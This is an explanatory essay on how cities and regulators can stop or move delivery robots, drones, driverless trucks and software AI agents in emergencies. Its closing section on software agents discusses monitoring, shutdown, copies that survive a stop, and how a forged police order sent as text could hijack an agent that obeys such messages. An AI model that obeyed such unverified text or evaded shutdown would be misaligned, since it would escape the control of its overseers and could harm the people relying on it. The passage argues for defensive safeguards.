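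Los Angeles could order delivery robots out of an area well before California could do the same with driverless cars. When public safety may be at risk, LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) requires an operator to "deactivate and remove" every robot in an area once the city's transport department notifies it, and to keep them out until the city allows them back. Unlike California's order for cars, this one doesn't expire after a set time. But the rule sets no deadline for removal, and a fire captain has to go through the transport department to use it. The department can already publish special zones for robots in a machine-readable format. It could presumably publish emergency exclusions the same way, though its rules don't provide for that.

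Each robot in Los Angeles must carry an identifying number, a toll-free phone number and an email address. The operator must have someone available 24 hours a day for emergency removals, but it has two hours to deal with a robot that has broken down or parked in the wrong place.

Auburn, a small city in Washington state, has stricter rules. Operators must continuously monitor the phone number on their robots and retrieve a robot that blocks a pavement within an hour. The municipal code also bans robots from pavements less than five feet wide and requires that operators be able to make a robot follow a police officer's directions. The fine for a traffic violation is $200, which the operator's registered agent must pay. Emergency responders owe nothing for damage to a robot they must disable for public safety. California's rules for cars do not protect firefighters as clearly from liability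 for damage.

If a robot is involved in an incident that injures someone or causes at least $1,000 of damage, Auburn's police must receive its video and logs within 24 hours. A crash in Tallinn, Estonia, shows why this is useful. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot crossed against a red light and collided with a bus. The crash injured nine people, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). Tallinn's transport operator alleged that the robot left before police arrived. Starship said its data showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Under a rule like Auburn's, police would not have to rely on either side's account. But a robot that only delays a paramedic causes no damage, so Auburn's police might never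 see its video.

Other places have looser or less settled rules:

- San José's draft rules of July 2026 would have companies remove robots that freeze and block the way "within a reasonable amount of time", San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* reported.
- Virginia gives robots the rights and duties of pedestrians, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. That tells a robot's operator which traffic rules apply, but an officer can't question the robot or hand it a ticket.
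- Santa Monica's programme covers devices with a human "actively and physically controlling" their movements, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices*. A robot that steers itself may therefore fall outside it.
- In Glendale, the city council asked its staff to draft two proposals, one to regulate the robots and charge fees and the other to pause them, according to LAist.

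Even Los Angeles is reconsidering its programme. In October 2025 a City Council committee recommended that the transport department review who should enforce the rules (*Transportation Committee Report*, 2025).

### A stretcher on a narrow pavement

Suppose paramedics in Los Angeles are bringing a patient out of an apartment building. The pavement is five feet wide, with a wall on one side and parked cars on the other, and a delivery robot has stopped in the middle. If the robot and the stretcher are each two feet wide, the stretcher can't pass until the robot moves aside. Even with the robot right against the wall, only a foot is left over, which is too narrow for a paramedic to walk beside the patient.

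Under the current rules, a paramedic could call the number on the robot. The city sets no time limit for answering, and the two-hour limit is too long for a patient on a stretcher. The crew would probably lift the robot out of the way. Los Angeles limits robots to 100 pounds, so two people can do this in perhaps 15 seconds, but they may first have to put the stretcher down or find a bystander to help. The operator and the city might never learn that the robot had delayed a patient.

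With all six provisions in place, the robot would probably not be there. A dispatcher could send an avoidance message for the block when the ambulance set out. If the company took two minutes to act, a robot moving at 5 miles per hour would travel about 270 metres, compared with 1.3 kilometres for a car at 25. Paramedics often spend ten minutes or more with a patient indoors, so even a robot already on the block would have time to leave.

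If the message failed to reach the robot, the robot would need to recognise a raised palm and back away. If it didn't, a paramedic could still push it aside with one hand if the robot had a release that freed its wheels. Help from the company would be the slowest option even if someone answered within 30 seconds, because the crew could have moved the robot by then. The city could look for a pattern if the stop were logged, and could reduce the fleet under a permit condition if the stops continued.

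For delivery robots, then, the avoidance message and the wheel release would provide most of the benefit, while the telephone line, which is important for cars, would add little. A physical control would also be less dangerous on a delivery robot than on a robotaxi, because the robot has no passenger whom a police officer could trap by misusing it, and it is too slow and light to do as much harm if someone steals the key. Closing a block to robots for an hour only delays some meal deliveries, so a dispatcher could do it for many more calls than would be reasonable for cars.

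Some of these arguments don't extend to larger machines. DoorDash's Dot, which the company wants to introduce in San José, is about five feet tall and can travel up to 20 miles per hour in bike lanes. At that speed it would cover more than a kilometre in two minutes, so an avoidance message for Dot would have nearly the same problem as one for a car.

Robots are also entering buildings, where firefighters may encounter them in smoke. In August 2026, San Mateo County's supervisors told staff to draft a permit system for commercial humanoid robots, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. Supervisor Ray Mueller said permit data could help the county assess fires and other risks, and that the fees would help pay for responses to lithium-ion battery fires. If dispatchers had access to the permit records, they could also warn firefighters that a building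 contains such a robot.

### Drones and firefighting aircraft

Drones have had exclusion zones for longer than driverless cars have. When a wildfire breaks out, the fire agency asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a temporary flight restriction, which sets an area, a maximum altitude and a period. Pilots must check for restrictions before they take off, but a published restriction doesn't physically stop a drone.

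On 9 January 2025, during the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, a drone entered restricted airspace and hit a Super Scooper, a plane that scoops up water to drop on fires. The collision tore a hole of about three by six inches in the wing. The plane landed safely but was out of service for days during one of the city's worst fires. The drone's pilot had launched it from a parking garage in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flown it more than a mile and a half and lost sight of it. He later pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely. His lawyers said he had relied on its built-in geofencing, which had failed.

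Four days after the collision, the drone maker DJI replaced most of its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. The company argued that the operator should be responsible for the flight. The exclusion zone therefore depends on the cooperation of the pilots it is meant to stop.

Collision counts also understate the problem with drones. Fire commanders may ground their aircraft when someone sights a drone, because a collision at low altitude could kill a crew. Grounding them stops water drops on the fire even if the drone hits nothing. San Francisco's firefighters had the same difficulty with driverless car crash statistics that left out blocked fire engines.

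Remote identification (Remote ID) is meant to help officials find a drone's pilot. Most drones that need FAA registration must broadcast an identifying number, their position, and the location of either the pilot's controls or the take-off point. A nearby police officer can pick up the signal with a phone and walk to the pilot, but needs FAA records to match the number to a name. Recreational drones of up to 250 grams are exempt, and a pilot who intends to break the law can switch the signal off. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had given local police little help in using the system.

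Flight restrictions therefore work best on pilots who already want to obey them. Others have a reason to comply because Congress made it a crime in 2018 to use a drone to knowingly or recklessly interfere with wildfire suppression, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Still, officials can reach robotaxi operators far more easily than drone pilots, because a handful of companies control all the robotaxis in a city, while hundreds of thousands of people own drones. A company that receives an avoidance message can redirect its whole fleet with one command, and it could lose its permit if it doesn't.

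### Driverless trucks on a detour

California's April 2026 rules lifted a ban on autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more and require driverless trucks to stop at Highway Patrol weigh stations like other trucks, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy the trucks commercially, so emergency crews have probably had little experience with the new commercial rules.

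A detour is more dangerous for a truck than for a car because the truck may not fit. The California DMV limits commercial driverless trucks to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. It also bars them from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the roads are on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. When a closure forces a truck off its route, its remote assistant or remote driver "shall follow direction given by first responders" and traffic control staff.

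The next clause covers detours that would break a height, length or weight limit. The manufacturer must ensure that the truck can park legally while someone checks whether the detour is lawful and safe. Remote staff must not rely only on ordinary mapping apps, which don't show where trucks may go. They may use an alternative route only if safety requires the truck to keep moving, not simply to deliver its load on time.

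Suppose a police officer closes a highway after a crash and sends all traffic down a ramp to a street with a 13-foot bridge. A truck 13 feet 6 inches tall can't follow. A human driver would lean out and explain, and the officer might hold back the other cars while the truck reversed. California requires a voice device in robotaxis but not in driverless trucks, so the officer may have to telephone the company while directing traffic. The rule also seems to be written for trucks that have somewhere to park. There may be no such place on the ramp, and a truck that stops there to wait for an assessment blocks the only way out.

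The duty to follow directions also falls on the remote staff, not on the truck's software, which may still reject an assistant's suggestion. Even so, the clause is better than a simple order to obey, because it allows for the possibility that an officer doesn't know the truck's height and requires someone to check before the truck moves.

### Software agents

A software agent might send emails, buy goods or change files on a company's servers. It can do harm in an emergency without any physical presence, for example by filling a hospital's booking system with false appointments. Researchers have proposed several counterparts to the phone numbers, logs and stop controls that cities want for robots.

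In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show when an agent is part of an interaction, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommended making agents traceable to a user and easy to shut down.

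An identifier would be more useful in an emergency if it led to a contact who could act at once. Internet providers already publish addresses for reporting abuse, and an agent's identifier could point to a similar address with a guaranteed response time. But the record of Waymo's hotline suggests that the contact also needs the authority to stop the agent, and enough colleagues to handle many copies failing at the same time.

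Beyond that, the comparison with cars weakens. A fire department can draw a boundary around a block, but a software agent has no fixed location and may work on servers in several countries at once. The closest equivalent to an avoidance area is a list of systems that the agent must not enter. Websites have long published such requests in a file called robots.txt, which a program can ignore. But the owner of a computer system can also keep an agent out by rejecting its password or cutting off its account, and a fire captain has no such control over cars on an open street.

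Stopping one software agent may achieve little if hundreds of copies are running, or if it has left instructions that other programs will carry out later. A sudden stop can also do damage, just as a driverless car that stops for safety can block an ambulance. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some of them missing from both the old system and the new one.

It may also be unclear who should be responsible for the agent. One company may have trained the model, another built the product, a customer chosen the task, and a fourth party supplied the computer it runs on. For driverless cars, California avoids much of this confusion by making the permit holder responsible. But anyone can download an open model and run it privately, without a permit or a support line, so a rule that applied only to large companies would miss some agents.

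Finally, officials can't deal with a software agent in person. A firefighter can see that a car is blocking a hydrant, and the uniform helps show who is giving the order. Someone investigating an agent may see only its effects, hours later, and a forged police order sent as text can look exactly like a real one. An agent that obeyed every message that appeared to come from the police would be easy to hijack, so its operator would need to agree on a verified channel with the authorities beforehand.
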